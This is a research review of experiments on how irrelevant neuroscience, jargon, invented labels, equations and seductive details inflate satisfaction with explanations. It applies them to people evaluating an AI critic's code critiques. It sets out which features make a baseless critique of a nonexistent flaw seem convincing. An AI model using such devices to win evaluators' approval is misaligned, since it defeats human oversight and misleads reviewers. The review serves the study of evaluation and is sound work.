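
### Brain images

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reported that pictures of brain activity made research seem more credible. In one experiment, people read about invented studies, such as one claiming that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities engage the temporal lobe. They rated the research more highly when it came with a brain image than with a bar chart. But the chart showed only the total activity in the lobe, while the image also showed where the activity was. Since the argument rested on two activities using the same part of the brain, the image contained relevant evidence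 that the chart lacked.

Another of their experiments avoided this problem by comparing an article that had a brain image with the same article without one. People read a BBC News article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw it with a picture of the brain agreed more with its conclusion, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) wanted to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* reports their ten repetitions of the experiment, which used the original materials and 1,971 people in total. In half of the experiments, the article included criticism from experts, because the image had a larger effect in that version in the original data. The difference in agreement between articles with and without the image ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 of a point. Combining these results with the original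 data gave an estimate of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14, so any effect of a brain image on agreement with an article is trivial.

One possible reason the pictures failed was that the public had become wary of neuroscience since 2008. To test this, Michael and colleagues ran five replications of the text experiment with about 800 people, comparing bad explanations with and without neuroscience. Combined with the original result, the replications showed that adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). The text effect was less than half the size first reported, but it was still present, so general wariness could not explain why the pictures failed.

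The text and image experiments differed in more than the use of pictures. The BBC article was already about brain scans, so readers may have responded to the neuroscience in the text before they looked at the image. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a picture of the frontal lobes means little to someone who doesn't know what they do. Participants in the text experiments judged how satisfying an explanation was, while those in the image experiments said whether they agreed with a conclusion.

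Im and colleagues (2017) found that brain images combined with neuroscience text made articles on education seem more credible. However, The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that these articles were also longer and had richer images than the ones without neuroscience.

### What the experiments show together

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. Each experiment compared material containing neuroscience, as text or images, with similar material without it. Including neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical reader of the neuroscience version gives a higher rating than about 60% of those who read the other version.

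Results vary widely around the average. Bennett and McLaughlin attribute 87% of the variation to real differences among the experiments rather than chance. Their prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new experiment would fall, runs from −0.22 to 0.72. Removing eight outliers narrowed it to between 0.00 and 0.40. They then compared different kinds of experiment, still without the outliers.

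| Experiments | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without the eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Each person sees material with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each person sees only one kind | 0.18 |
| Only one kind, rated for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| Only one kind, rated for agreement or convincingness | 0.09 |

Neuroscience had a larger effect as text than as images. In an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), a brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when people had already seen the material without it, but had no effect on people who saw the image first. An evaluator who reads one critique at a time is closer to the people who saw the image first, because they had no earlier version to compare it with.

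The difference between satisfaction and agreement matters most for AI critics, because an evaluator has to give a verdict. On these figures, irrelevant neuroscience increases people's satisfaction with an explanation about three times as much as their agreement with it. But Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs a planned test. The pattern also overlaps with the difference between text and images, because 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement were the brain-image experiment by McCabe and Castel and its ten replications. The other seven also found little effect (between −0.08 and 0.12), but some of those used images too. The effect of irrelevant text on what people believe has therefore been tested much less than the table suggests.

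In a single experiment, Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) measured both whether people felt they understood a piece of research and whether they found it convincing. Adding neuroscience raised people's sense of having understood the research by 0.94 standard deviations and their rating of its quality by a modest amount. It did not make the research more convincing or affect people's ability to detect a flaw in it.

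Results from mock juries varied widely and are hard to compare with the other findings. Evidence of a brain abnormality can make a defendant seem less to blame but also more dangerous, and these impressions may cancel out in a verdict. Such evidence is also often relevant to the case, so a juror who takes a brain injury into account isn't making the same mistake as a reader who accepts a mention of the frontal lobes as an explanation.

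Publication bias could have inflated the average. Small studies with null results were scarcer than expected, and only one of the four unpublished studies Bennett and McLaughlin knew of found a significant effect. They note that the small studies may also have produced larger effects because most measured satisfaction. The meta-analysis also pooled good and circular explanations, so it cannot show whether neuroscience narrows the gap between them.

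### Recent replications

Väth and colleagues used ratings from a lecture that one of them gave every year from 2008 to biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen. Each student rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge item from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without, 0.07 with). The students responded somewhat like the experts of 2008, but the results varied widely from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

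The team then ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. They had hoped for 1,000 participants and got usable data from 430, ranging from people without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Each rated up to four of the original 18 items. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise increased. Väth and colleagues regard this as broad support for the effect.

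However, they found no sign that neuroscience affected good and bad explanations differently. They had also moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence in every item, which had seemed to weaken its effect on the attentional-blink item in 2015. So the neuroscience may have been less likely to hide the circularity of an explanation in their study than in the original.

Their other results are discouraging about explanations in general. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Ratings differed about as much between items as between good and circular explanations. Even some experts gave a 2 or 3 to an explanation that only restated the finding.

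The wider claim about reductive explanations has weaker support. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that failed to reproduce the effect, using materials similar or identical to the originals. An earlier conference poster, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), also reported no difference between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservative and liberal participants.

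A student project had already failed to replicate Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), the journal article that made the general claim. According to FORRT's page on *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, part of an open-science group's catalogue of replications, the project found no significant benefit from reductive material (p = 0.376). But it also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062), a difference that was one of the strongest results in the original. Because the project missed such a large effect, its failure to find a small one is only weak evidence against the small one. The three experiments by Wilson and colleagues are much better evidence.

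Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. Bennett and McLaughlin had looked for such a change in the neuroscience experiments and found a decline of about 0.01 standard deviations a year, too small to distinguish from no decline. A simpler possibility is that the reductive effect was always small. The original difference of 0.22 of a point was about an eighth of a standard deviation.

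### How much of the effect is left

The best-supported claim is that people without expertise tend to find explanations of behaviour somewhat more satisfying when the text mentions the brain, even irrelevantly. Several teams have found this after controlling for length. It is less clear whether neuroscience specifically makes circular reasoning harder to notice, because later experiments produced conflicting results on whether it helps bad explanations more than good ones. Adding pictures of brains barely increases readers' agreement.

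An AI critic that reviews code will rarely mention the frontal lobes, so this evidence applies to it only if irrelevant detail from other technical fields has the same effect. Suppose a critique says that a sorting function is inefficient because it takes longer than it should, and adds that Python stores each integer as a separate object in memory. The reason is circular, and the detail about memory is true but doesn't show that this function is slow. If people generally like reductive explanations, the detail should make the critique more satisfying, but that general liking is the part of this research that Wilson and colleagues could not reproduce.

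The participants also had an easier question than an evaluator does. Hopkins and colleagues told their participants that the findings came "from solid, replicable research" and that only the explanations varied in quality. The lizards really do bob their heads, so a reader who liked a bad explanation was wrong only about the reason. When a critic reports a flaw that doesn't exist, there is nothing to explain, and an evaluator used to judging explanations may never check whether the function is slow at all.

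## Technical terms, labels and equations that seem to fill a gap

Critiques of code and mathematics are full of technical terms, and studies of how such terms affect readers seem to contradict each other. Some find that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, others that it makes people lose interest and resist the science.

### When jargon helps and when it hurts

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 adults, who each read three paragraphs about scientific topics. Half of them read versions with jargon. These readers found the text harder to process, even when it defined the terms. They also identified less with the science community and reported less interest and understanding. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, thinks definitions come too late to help. "They already feel like that this message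 isn't for them," We Rep STEM quotes her as saying. An earlier study with the same participants found that jargon also made people less willing to believe the science, which is consistent with the idea that claims seem truer when they are easier to process.

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that researchers who found benefits had typically added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while those who found harm had typically replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants in all, and used the first three to separate these differences.

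One topic was why some candy gives off light when someone crushes it. The plain circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third was about as short as the first but replaced its plain words with technical ones: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

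The complete explanation gave the steps in between. Crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy that can be absorbed and then re-emerge as visible light. Complete explanations also came with and without jargon. The plain explanation of how scented candles could cause bladder cancer described dangerous chemicals that attach to our genetic material and damage it. The technical version called the chemicals aromatic hydrocarbons and mentioned "deoxyribonucleic acid adducts". A third kind of explanation, which Cruz and Lombrozo called minimal, gave only part of the mechanism.

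Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of each plain version and how much jargon changed it.

| | Plain version | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction: minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction: complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility: circular | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
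| Comprehensibility: minimal | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Comprehensibility: complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to other explanations had no detectable effect on satisfaction, and replacing their plain words with it made them less satisfying. It never made an explanation easier to understand. Minimal explanations followed the same pattern as complete ones, so even a partial mechanism seems enough to stop jargon from raising satisfaction.

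Adding jargon to both circular and complete explanations narrowed the gap between their satisfaction ratings from 1.59 points to 0.83. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so someone who accepted explanations on satisfaction alone would have a d' of about 0.87 without jargon and 0.45 with it. These d' values are only a rough illustration, because different people rated the two kinds of explanation and nobody had to accept or reject anything. A fourth experiment, with 1,014 participants, compared circular and complete explanations in a single design. Added jargon raised satisfaction with the circular ones by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with the complete ones almost unchanged (−0.04).

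Jargon also made readers less confident that they could judge the claim and more inclined to ask an expert first. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, a conference paper on the first three experiments, lists both effects among jargon's harms. The later article calls deference to experts arguably beneficial, since laypeople usually can't judge scientific explanations on their own. That seems right if the evaluator has a specialist to consult and time to do so.

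In a later commentary, *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, Rogers and Shulman (2025) say these results offer fresh insights into whether scientists should write technically or plainly for the public. But Cruz and Lombrozo did not measure interest in science, so their results don't test that part of the case against jargon.

### The missing step

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice when an explanation leaves something out, and then assume that an unfamiliar term supplies it. A reader of the plain circular explanation can see a gap between the crushing and the light. "Charged leptons collide" looks like the missing step. She may not know what a lepton is, but she assumes that the phrase would answer the question for someone who did. A complete explanation has no obvious gap, so jargon can only make it harder to read.

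To test this, they asked participants in the fourth experiment how many gaps each explanation had. Jargon made circular explanations seem less "gappy", and had a smaller effect on complete ones. They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For circular explanations, jargon increased satisfaction by 0.48 of a point through perceived gaps and by another 0.37 that did not pass through them. For complete explanations, the estimated increase through perceived gaps was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero.

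Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the test with invented words, because "charged leptons" could be informative to readers who know that electrons are charged leptons and that static electricity involves electrons. An explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases mentioned "dryholysis and egenacidosis" in place of hydrolysis and acidogenesis. The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying, and saw fewer gaps in them, when the invented words were included. The drop in perceived gaps accounted for 0.32 of a point of the increase in satisfaction, and the remaining 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero.

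A further experiment put the explanations into social media posts and replaced real words that might have given readers a clue, changing "base excision repair" to "bensatonicity". Among 1,012 participants, jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 of a point, and each extra point of perceived gaps was associated with 0.65 less satisfaction. Jargon therefore raised satisfaction indirectly by 0.29 (0.44 × 0.65), through perceived gaps, and had no direct effect.

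These analyses are weaker evidence about cause than they appear. Participants rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other, and anyone who liked an explanation for some other reason may have reported fewer gaps in it. The experiments show that jargon changed both ratings, but not that one change caused the other.

Cruz and Lombrozo also considered whether jargon makes explanations more satisfying by making the writer seem expert. Jargon did raise the writer's perceived expertise, but it did so for both circular and complete explanations. If perceived expertise fully explained the effect, they argue, jargon should have made complete explanations more satisfying too.

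The argument isn't conclusive. Jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. In the first experiments, it also lowered the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 of a point, but that of circular ones by only 0.10. Perceived expertise could therefore have increased satisfaction with both kinds, with the loss of clarity cancelling the increase for complete ones. The two accounts also make similar predictions about a reader who meets an unfamiliar term in a critique. She may think that the term explains the flaw, that the critic must know its subject, or both.

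### Making readers look for it

If readers merely assume that the term fills the gap, getting them to look for the missing step should make the term less appealing. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of getting readers to look for it.

In one experiment, 1,026 people rated explanations, spent at least 30 seconds answering a follow-up question about each, and then rated the explanations again. For the scented candles, the question was how the dangerous chemicals cause changes in cell replication. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. In the second ratings, jargon raised the scores of circular explanations by 0.41 of a point less than it had in the first (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64). The published coefficients imply that the effect fell from roughly 0.95 to 0.55. For complete explanations, the effect of jargon did not clearly change.

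In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, and then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon. After writing, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 of a point and rose by 0.13 for the plain versions. This halved the advantage of jargon, from about 1.08 points to 0.53.

Neither exercise eliminated the advantage. The experiments also had no group that simply rated the explanations twice, so some of the decline could have come from the passage of time. This is a particular worry in the writing experiment, where participants were looking back at explanations they had read several steps earlier and may have forgotten the technical terms.

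Jargon also inflated people's opinion of how well they could explain. Before writing, participants expected others to rate their explanation about 0.8 of a point higher if they had read a version with jargon. After writing, the difference was about 0.2. Cruz and Lombrozo examined the explanations of 374 participants who had made a proper attempt, and only 22.3% of those written after reading jargon contained any jargon.

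In the final experiment, another 421 people rated these explanations. The writers underestimated their ratings in every condition, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that those who had read jargon would overestimate theirs. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also examined how well the writers' expectations correlated with the ratings they received.

| What the writer did | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
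|---|---|---|
| Read a plain explanation | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon and used it | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Read jargon and did not use it | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Only the 0.06 correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had read jargon and later failed to reproduce it had little idea how others would judge their explanation before they tried to write it, and somewhat more idea afterward. But all six correlations are weak, and Cruz and Lombrozo did not correct for testing several of them.

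The opinion of other laypeople is also an odd standard of comparison. They rated explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 of a point higher than explanations by people who had read plain versions. A writer could get better at predicting these ratings without learning anything about whether her explanation was correct.

### Names that explain nothing

A single name can have a similar effect. In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and the examiners applaud. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether people find such answers satisfying, in three experiments with 160 adults in each.

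In one scenario, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some participants read that he did so because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read that he has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The invented name raised satisfaction with the explanation from 3.40 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. It also lowered the blame participants assigned from 5.40 to 4.55, but didn't significantly change how likely they were to find the person guilty in court.

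In the second experiment, Giffin and colleagues replaced "tendency" with "a condition that is defined by a tendency", to test whether the name worked only by suggesting a recognised condition. Explanations with the name were still more satisfying (4.39 against 3.58), but the effect on blame was no longer detectable. The third experiment described a condition that causes the tendency, and they found no significant benefit from the name. They concluded that people ordinarily take a name as a sign of an underlying cause, so a name adds nothing once the text mentions a cause.

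However, the figures for the third experiment are inconsistent. The article's table gives averages of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, which would mean the name still helped a little. The statistical tests in the text imply that the unnamed version averaged about 4.3. If the tests are right, stating a cause did remove the effect of the name, but if the table is right, the experiment is too small to show whether it did.

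Giffin and colleagues also asked participants whether experts recognised the disorder, and the name made no significant difference to their answers. This is some evidence against the idea that a name works by suggesting expert approval.

Hemmatian and Sloman showed in 2018 that people prefer explanations whose labels are "entrenched", meaning in common use in a community. *Explaining without Information* summarises four experiments in which people rated explanations with unentrenched labels as less comprehensive and less natural. They did so even when the label only named the thing to be explained, and even when a group of experts had coined the unentrenched label. Most participants in the last two experiments could not report that entrenchment had influenced them, so asking evaluators whether a familiar term swayed them is unlikely to reveal much.

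*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* extends the finding to psychiatric and other diagnoses. In one scenario, a psychiatrist who has never heard of favoniphobia asks why a patient has certain symptoms, and her colleagues answer that the patient has favoniphobia. People, including mental health professionals, rated explanations like this more highly when the diagnosis was in common use. Molnar and Sloman, in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, report a similar pattern among American partisans, who found a circular explanation more informative when some political community used its label.

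These results seem compatible with the findings on "dryholysis", even though nobody uses that word. Cruz and Lombrozo compared an invented term with no term at all, whereas the research on entrenchment compared common labels with uncommon ones. Participants who read about dryholysis also had no reason to suspect that the word was invented. Cruz and Lombrozo say that their effects probably depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant. An evaluator who looked up a critic's unfamiliar term and found no trace of it would have good reason to drop that assumption.

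### An equation from another paper

Mathematics can also impress readers who can't assess it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each rated two abstracts from 0 to 100 for the quality of the research. One was about food-sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects a person's chances of getting a job. At the end of one of them, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects", with this equation:

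$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

He had adapted the sentence from a study of reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

The equation raised ratings by an average of 4.7 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The increase was 6.6 points among the 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among the 31 with degrees in other fields such as education. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 16 people had medical degrees, too few to say much about. The effect was at least as large among people who had read more than a hundred research reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

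Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but he acknowledges that the groups may have differed in other ways. The extra sentence also claimed that the researchers had built a model, so readers who couldn't follow the equation might reasonably have given them credit for the additional work. The result comes from a single experiment, and a replication should test this second explanation by adding a control sentence that describes an equally irrelevant model in plain words.

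The equation doesn't fit the gap-filling account neatly either. Both abstracts came from well-cited papers in good journals and had no obvious gap for an equation to fill. Readers may have treated the mathematics as a sign of rigour, which is closer to the idea that jargon signals expertise.

### Which critiques jargon would help

The gap-filling account predicts that technical terms will add most to the persuasiveness of critiques that explain least. Suppose a critic reports that a function isn't safe to call from several threads at once because simultaneous calls can give wrong results. This explanation is circular. If the critic writes instead that the function "violates linearizability under concurrent access", a reader who doesn't know the term may think it gives the reason. If the function actually uses only local variables and never changes anything the threads share, the reported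 flaw doesn't exist, and the technical wording has hidden the fact that the critic gave no reason to believe in it. The evaluator could expose this by asking which two operations would have to overlap to produce a wrong result, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's follow-up questions did.

The prediction concerns incomplete explanations, which are not necessarily wrong. Cruz and Lombrozo varied how much of the mechanism an explanation contained, but not whether the mechanism was correct. A critic can give a circular explanation of a real flaw, and jargon then makes the evaluator more likely to accept something true. A critic can also describe a false flaw in complete, plausible detail without needing jargon. Technical terms would make it harder to tell real flaws from false ones only if critics explain the false ones less fully, and someone would have to check that for each critic.

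Most of the evidence comes from members of the public reading about unfamiliar subjects. Cruz and Lombrozo think better-informed or more sceptical readers might respond differently, and Eriksson's results by field also suggest this. An experienced programmer will know many of a critic's terms and can check whether they apply. But the same programmer may be a layperson in cryptography or numerical analysis, and is most likely to mistake an unfamiliar term for a reason when a critique covers such subjects.

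## Interesting detail, apparent mechanism and the feeling of understanding

Besides using technical terms, a critique can hold a reader's attention with a memorable fact or describe in detail how something goes wrong. Either can leave her feeling that she understands the flaw. Educational psychologists have studied memorable but irrelevant facts since the 1980s, but they measured what students learned, not what they believed. Evidence on how a feeling of understanding turns into belief comes from other experiments, and philosophers disagree about how far to trust the feeling.

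### Seductive details

A seductive detail is interesting material that is irrelevant to what a text should teach. For example, a lesson on how lightning forms might mention that swimmers are easy targets. Readers remember the remark, but it doesn't help them understand how a cloud becomes charged.

*Inconsistent seduction* (Tislar and Steelman, 2021) describes an early experiment by Garner and colleagues in which 93% of people who read a plain passage reported all of its main ideas, compared with 43% of those who read a passage with seductive details. But the passage with seductive details was nearly 40% longer, and the extra reading could explain part of the difference.

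Later studies found smaller effects. Rey's 2012 meta-analysis of 39 studies found that seductive details lowered recall by 0.30 standard deviations. They lowered scores on transfer tests, which ask people to apply what they learned to new problems, by 0.48. But of the 39 studies, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it.

In 2020 Sundararajan and Adesope combined results from 58 papers, covering 7,521 participants. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) presented their findings as a warning about jokes, cat videos and background music in lessons. Seductive details lowered scores by 0.37 standard deviations in studies that measured only recall and by 0.41 in studies that measured both recall and transfer. In six results from studies that measured only transfer, scores tended to be higher with seductive details, but not significantly.

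The newest estimate is lower. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an average loss of 0.16 standard deviations across 177 results from 50 studies, with the largest loss in comprehension. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who reads the details would score below about 56% of the students who don't.

Tislar and Steelman tried to control for length. They gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics with interesting details, dull details of the same length and reading level, or no added details. Among students who had a list of learning objectives, those who saw interesting details averaged 8.78 out of 10 on a test of the main content, and those who saw dull ones averaged 9.60. Without the list, the type of detail made no significant difference. Tislar and Steelman had instead expected the objectives to protect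 students from the effect. But the average score across all groups was 9.01, so the test may have been too easy to reveal much.

### Three accounts of the harm

Harp and Mayer (1998), in *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, compared three accounts of why such details interfere with learning. The details might distract readers from the main ideas, keep them from connecting one step of the explanation with the next, or suggest the wrong organising idea. In the third case, a reader who begins with injured swimmers may take the passage to be about what lightning does to people, and then try to fit the physics around that.

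Harp and Mayer tested three explanations for the effect in four experiments. Neither highlighting the main ideas nor stating the learning objectives reduced it, though both should have helped if the problem were distraction. Wording that made the structure of the passage clearer didn't reduce it either, as it should have if the problem were disruption. In the fourth experiment, putting the details at the beginning made the effect worse, and putting them at the end reduced it. Harp and Mayer concluded that the details lead readers to organise the material around the wrong idea.

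The result for details at the beginning of the passage is more informative, because all three accounts predict less harm from details at the end, which the reader reaches after finishing the explanation. Details at the beginning don't interrupt the explanation either, so the disruption account gives no reason to expect them to do the most harm.

Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023), in *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, tested the accounts again with 248 people and a German version of the lightning lesson. Some participants learned in advance that the details were irrelevant and would not be on the test. Others learned that the details concerned a different topic and should be treated separately. This second instruction should help if readers struggle because they try to connect the details with the explanation. The table shows how many of nine main ideas each group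 recalled, how relevant they thought the details were, and what share of their time they reported spending on them.

| Version of the lesson | Ideas recalled (0–9) | Rated relevance of details (1–5) | Time spent on details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seductive details | 2.56 | | |
| Details, with a warning that they were irrelevant | 2.48 | 2.61 | 17% |
| Details, with an instruction to treat them separately | 2.09 | 3.28 | 33% |
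| Details, with no instruction | 1.77 | 3.49 | 22% |

The warning almost eliminated the loss of recall. Kienitz and colleagues concluded that seductive details do harm by leading people to think about irrelevant content, not by disrupting the explanation.

Their figures are more compatible with disruption than that. People who treated the topics separately said they had spent a third of their time on the details, more than any other group, yet they recalled slightly more than people who received no instruction. That difference wasn't significant, but Kienitz and colleagues calculated that the comparison had a power of only 0.37, which means a study of that size would miss a real difference as large as the one they observed about 63% of the time. The details also had no significant effect on the transfer test.

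### What this means for checking an argument

None of these experiments asked students to decide whether the lesson was true or to find an error in it, so the results don't show that an interesting detail makes a false claim more credible. The results matter for an evaluator because she has to know an argument's steps to check it, and seductive details seem to make people lose track of the steps.

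Suppose a critic reports that a function reads past the end of a block of memory, and opens the critique by comparing the flaw to Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 that let attackers read the memory of web servers. The comparison gives the reader a famous security disaster as an organising idea, but she needs to find out whether the function checks the requested length before reading. If it does, the flaw doesn't exist, however serious Heartbleed was. Harp and Mayer's last experiment suggests that the comparison would do more harm at the beginning of the critique than at the end.

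An evaluator has an advantage over the students, though, because she can reread the critique while she checks it, whereas they had to rely on memory. The effect may depend on how much the test relies on memory. Yoo and Catrambone (2017), in *Emotional and Cognitive Interest*, showed 93 undergraduates videos about digestion. One version included irrelevant facts, such as that researchers were experimenting with 3D-printed livers. Students who saw it scored lower than the control group when they wrote down everything they could remember (7.00 points against 8.10). But the irrelevant facts had no discernible effect on a test of specific questions, nearly half of which required an inference.

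### The illusion of explanatory depth

A reader who remembers every step of an explanation can still overestimate how well she understands it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, speedometers and flush toilets. Participants first learned what each point on the seven-point scale meant.

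Participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that depended on knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to forward flight, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and reconsidered how much they had known at the start.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The ratings rose again after participants read an expert's explanation. The illusion also appeared for natural phenomena such as tides, but it was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries and absent for procedures and the plots of films, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

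*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) attributes the illusion to properties that set explanatory knowledge apart from other kinds. Rozenblit and Keil had suggested several. People can work out much about a device while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. They also confuse knowing what a part does with knowing how it does it. An explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard to tell when one knows enough, whereas someone who can't name the capital of Brazil finds out as soon as she tries. People also seldom have to produce explanations.

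Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Thinking about zips doesn't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of snow, so some of the fall in Rozenblit and Keil's ratings could be a general loss of confidence, and the lower ratings aren't necessarily accurate.

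Reading a critique should encourage the illusion in an evaluator. Because the critique is in front of her, she can point to each step without being able to reproduce any of them. She may also know that a lock prevents two threads from changing a value at once, but not how it does so, and therefore miss an error in the critic's description of the lock. This extrapolates from Rozenblit and Keil's findings, since their participants were judging their own knowledge rather than a stranger's claim.

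### More causes, better explanation

Readers of everyday explanations seem to prefer more complex ones, although philosophers often say that a simpler explanation is better, other things being equal. In one experiment, 235 people each read one of 24 explanations, most of them by users of Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. Explanations rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49), as did those that mentioned more separate causes (0.64).

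Quality ratings also correlated strongly with how well an explanation's parts fitted together (0.82) and how well it was written (0.79), and less strongly with how well it fitted what the reader already knew (0.47). Ratings of whether the evidence was credible or relevant did not significantly predict quality ratings. These are correlations across only 24 texts, so they can't show what caused the ratings.

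The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, varying the number of causes. They gave 90 people questions such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted rural families and ethnic minorities. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines. A third combined the two. On average, 75 of the 90 participants rated the combined answers more highly than the single ones.

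A joined answer was also about twice as long as either of its parts, so the preference for length that Weisberg and colleagues found could explain some of the difference. Another result is more worrying for anyone who relies on readers to check claims. One explanation wrongly said that China's death rate had fallen, when it had risen slightly since the policy began. The researchers suggest that people may assume a cause is real unless they are explicitly judging whether it is.

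In earlier experiments, Lombrozo (2007) found that people preferred simpler explanations, but her participants had to choose which causes were responsible for an effect. The researchers suggest that people who rate a finished explanation want to see enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

Whether this preference is sensible for a critique depends on whether the additional causes make it more likely that the critic has found a real flaw. Suppose a critic describes two independent ways a function could crash, each with a 60% chance of being real. The critique has only a 36% chance of being right about both, but an 84% chance of being right about at least one, compared with 60% if it had described only one. But if both depend on the same mistaken assumption about the input, including the second doesn't raise the chance of having found a flaw.

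Now suppose the critic describes a single way the function could crash, in five steps that must all occur. If each step has a 90% chance of being correct given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). Adding steps can make the crash seem inevitable while giving the critic more ways to be wrong. The joined answers in the second experiment added separate causes, so the results don't show whether people also prefer longer chains. In the first experiment, the average number of steps between cause and effect was unrelated to quality.

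### From explaining a claim to believing it

The things people explained in these experiments were real, like the lizards' head-bobbing. A flaw that an AI critic reports may not be real, so it matters whether feeling good about an explanation leads people to believe that the thing it explains exists.

One way to test this is to reduce the feeling of understanding and see whether the belief weakens. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking Americans to explain how policies would work made them feel they understood the policies less and also made their positions more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the work with about 1,050 people. Felt understanding fell again, but positions did not become more moderate, so people can lose confidence in their understanding and keep the belief.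 Factual beliefs might respond differently, because people also hold political positions because of their values.

Explaining a claim can also make people more confident in it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people who were asked to explain or imagine a possibility afterwards thought it more likely to be true. In one of these, by Carroll (1978), people imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. Each group became more likely to predict the victory it had imagined, although the task gave neither group any new information about the election.

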